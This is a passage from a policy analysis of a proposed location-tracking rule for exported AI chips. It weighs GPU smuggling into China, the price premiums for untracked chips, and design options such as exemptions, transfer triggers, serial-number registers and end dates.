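Mulligan reports that the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers took 100,000 restricted GPUs into China in 2024. The estimate ranged from tens of thousands to one million, depending on the assumptions. Erich Grunewald of IAPS estimated that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models.

Court cases give firmer figures but cover only the smugglers officials caught. In August 2025, US authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in California over the alleged smuggling of tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs, according to GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, cites a $2.5 billion smuggling case, probably this one. At $30,000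 to $50,000 a chip, including its share of the server's price, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 to 83,000 chips.

An even larger set of purchases went through Malaysia. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. In the year from December 2024, its Malaysian affiliate imported goods declared at $4.6 billion from Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The newspaper's sources said many of the chips went on to China. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed and its affiliates in 2025.

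In late 2024, before most of those imports, US officials visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and found advanced chips still in their boxes. The officials saw this as a sign that the chips might be going to China. A tracking rule that exempted chips already abroad would exempt boxed chips like these, which are much easier to divert than chips in a working data center.

### How much of the premium tracking would cause

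Tracking has not caused any of the premium so far, because no government has yet required it. The ban alone doesn't explain the recent rise either, since the B300 was off limits to Chinese buyers the whole time its price rose from 1.2 to five or six times the American price.

Pan and colleagues' sources attributed the rise in early 2026 mainly to the crackdown on smuggling, particularly the case against Liaw. But demand was also growing fast. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the tokens processed worldwide rose from 5 percent to 32 percent in the year to March 2026. Delays to legal sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, also pushed up B300 prices. The price history shows that the premium can grow quickly when smuggling gets harder. But nobody has separated these causes, so it is unclear how much of the growth enforcement caused.

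An effective tracking rule would probably raise prices in China in the same way. Suppose Chinese buyers purchase 5 percent fewer chips for every 10 percent rise in price. If tracking cut the smuggled supply by 10 percent, the price would rise by a little over 20 percent. People who already had smuggled chips in China would also gain, whether or not the rule exempted old chips abroad.

The tracking rule creates the premium on untracked chips, while the exemption increases the number of chips that sell at that premium and probably makes each one a little cheaper. If the rule covered old chips too, fewer untracked chips would be left outside China for smugglers to buy, and they might pay even more for each one.

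Once a rule was in force, researchers could measure the premium on untracked chips directly by comparing resale prices outside China for two chips of the same model, one exported shortly before the start date and the other shortly after. If the untracked chip sold for $50 more, buyers would just be avoiding the cost of compliance. A difference of several thousand dollars would suggest that some buyers wanted to conceal what they did with the chips.

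### What could bring the premium down

Legal sales would do the most to lower the premium. In 2026 Washington began to allow sales of the H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). If Nvidia passed on the whole charge, a legal H200 would cost a third more than elsewhere (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). If legal supply were plentiful, few buyers would pay a smuggler more than that for a similar chip, except those who couldn't get a licence. The premium on the much faster B300 would shrink less. As of April, though, none of the H200s had shipped, and in November Beijing was still reluctant to let companies buy them.

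Better Chinese chips would have a similar effect. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that some of China's largest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei chips in April, after a new AI model was a sign that the chips could perform very well. Nvidia still had 55 percent of the Chinese market at the time. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted by China Money Network, thought that companies could now do advanced AI work without Nvidia, though more slowly and with more effort.

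The remote-access rule of November 2026 limits how much computing power foreign data centers can rent to Chinese companies. It could raise the premium instead, because some of those companies may turn to smuggled chips.

### When a lawful sale ends the exemption

The transfer trigger requires owners to add location verification to an old chip before they sell it or move it to another country. This affects lawful owners much more than smugglers. It could discourage sales to buyers who would put the chips to better use, and lower the price lawful buyers will pay.

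Suppose a company with 50 old A100s could sell them lawfully for $5,000 each, while a smuggler offers $6,000. Staying within the law costs the company $1,000 a chip. Now suppose the chips can't run the tracking software, so a new owner would need a yearly inspection that costs $400 a chip. If the chips have three years left, a lawful buyer would pay only $3,800. The smuggler still offers $6,000, so staying within the law now costs the company $2,200 a chip. (These figures are invented.)

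If the company valued the chips at $4,500 for its own use, it would have sold them before the rule but would now keep them, even though another company could use them better. The same problem arises when a company wants to move old chips between its own data centers in two countries. Owners of exempt coal plants had no illegal buyer offering a higher price.

The trigger would rarely stop the sale of a chip that can run the software. The amendment also lets the department vary the required mechanisms by region and company, depending on the risk of smuggling. Resale could therefore cost much more in one country than in another.

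Tracking might even raise a chip's price on the legal market. The amendment asks the department to recommend ways of loosening export controls for chips that have the mechanisms. If looser controls let owners sell tracked chips in more countries, many would install the update on their old chips without waiting for a sale. Tracking could also reassure buyers that a second-hand chip hadn't come from smugglers.

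A new restriction can quickly bring chips onto the resale market. The Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. By 25 November, sellers were offering thousands of B300s that they had meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, according to CNBC's sources, whom Stan cites. One of them, Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said the surge came directly from the rule. Data centers in Asia were also trying to rent spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices dipped.

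Lawful prices seem to have softened while smuggled servers in China were selling for several times the American price. A transfer trigger could widen that kind of gap. But the new rule probably didn't cause the high Chinese prices, since Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, had already reported a markup of $2.8 million on 7 November. The rule also took away a group of customers, which is a much bigger shock than a requirement to install software.

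### Buying before the rule starts

An exemption based on a date gives people a reason to act before that date. Utilities had 13 months before the 1978 cut-off, which was too little time to plan a coal plant from scratch, so only an owner with a project almost ready could have started construction in time.

Chip buyers could act much faster. Under Huizenga's amendment, the department would have 210 days after the law's passage to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to propose. If the department used all the time allowed, buyers would have about five months between that report and the final rule.

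Most buyers would have no reason to buy early. If the cost of computing falls by 30 percent a year, a $30,000 chip stored for three months loses about $2,600 in value, far more than the $63 saved by avoiding tracking. Chip prices have been rising in 2026, so the loss might be smaller, but few companies would stockpile chips for that saving. A smuggler who expects tracking to cost $20,000 a chip, however, would have good reason to buy early.

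Chinese companies may have stocked up on chips before an earlier deadline. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought many chips of the A100's generation before the American ban of autumn 2022, according to TechPowerUp. But ByteDance was about to lose access to those chips altogether, so it had a much stronger reason to buy early than an ordinary company facing a tracking rule would have.

The shortage of chips would limit a rush, since Nvidia can't suddenly make many more. But Nvidia could still send more of its output abroad before the start date and less to American customers, who would be exempt either way. Resellers could also export chips from American warehouses. The department could watch for large orders from new companies in the months before the rule, since a shell company is a more worrying early buyer than an established cloud provider.

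### Updating and registering old chips

A free software update would remove most of the harm to lawful resale. It would reach fairly recent chips that are connected to a network and whose owners cooperate. It would miss chips on isolated networks and chips already smuggled. It would also miss A100s unless Nvidia extended its software to them.

Each chip that got the update would leave smugglers with one fewer untracked chip to buy, so the remaining ones would be worth more to them. An owner who hoped to sell to a smuggler could decline the update. A voluntary update would therefore help officials narrow their search but do little to stop the owners most tempted to sell.

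A register of serial numbers would cover more chips because it requires no change to the hardware or software. Every lawful owner, even one with old A100s on an isolated network, could report which chips it had and where they were. Huizenga's amendment would let the department keep such a register, but the department may lack the power to make owners or sellers of chips already abroad contribute to it.

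Registration wouldn't prove that a chip was where its owner said, but it would make someone responsible if the chip went missing. Suppose a smuggler offers $20,000 more than the lawful price, and an owner who sells has a 10 percent chance of getting caught. With a fine of more than $200,000 per chip, the owner would lose more on average from the fine than the extra $20,000 gained from the sale. The fine wouldn't deter a shell company that plans to disappear, so officials would need to inspect new and unfamiliar owners sooner than established ones. Rewarding informants could also raise the chance of getting caught. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected.

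Serial numbers can also get lost. GamersNexus found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. According to China Money Network, The Information reported in 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used thousands of chips that smugglers removed from equipment abroad and then brought into China. Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched. A number printed on a server or circuit board is of little use once someone has taken the equipment apart, so a register should use the chip's internal cryptographic identity if the chip has one.

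### An end date and conditions on support

If the exemption ended on a fixed date, every chip abroad would then need some form of location verification. This would cover lawful owners who never sell or move their chips, whom the transfer trigger misses. Congress would probably have to add an end date to the bill. It would not affect smuggled chips, because their holders already ignore the law.

Owners might sell off their old chips just before the deadline. An old coal boiler stops polluting when its owner closes it to avoid buying a scrubber, but an owner who gives up an old A100 to avoid yearly inspections may sell it to someone who ships it to China. The government could require proof that the owner had destroyed the chip or sold it to a registered buyer, and could pay a small reward for destroying chips that can't run the software. Accepting cheap audits for those chips would also give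 fewer owners a reason to get rid of them.

Nvidia could require customers to register their old chips before they can get repairs, software updates or new orders. This would affect cloud companies and other large customers, which need all three. Nvidia already uses this kind of influence. Udinmwen reports that the company told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, and that they rushed to respond even though one source expected the requirement to hurt business.

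Nvidia has much less influence over people who don't expect to deal with it again, such as a company that is closing down and selling its chips. It has even less in China. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for smuggled systems, yet buyers there have paid large premiums for them, and the independent repair shops can fix at least some of what breaks.
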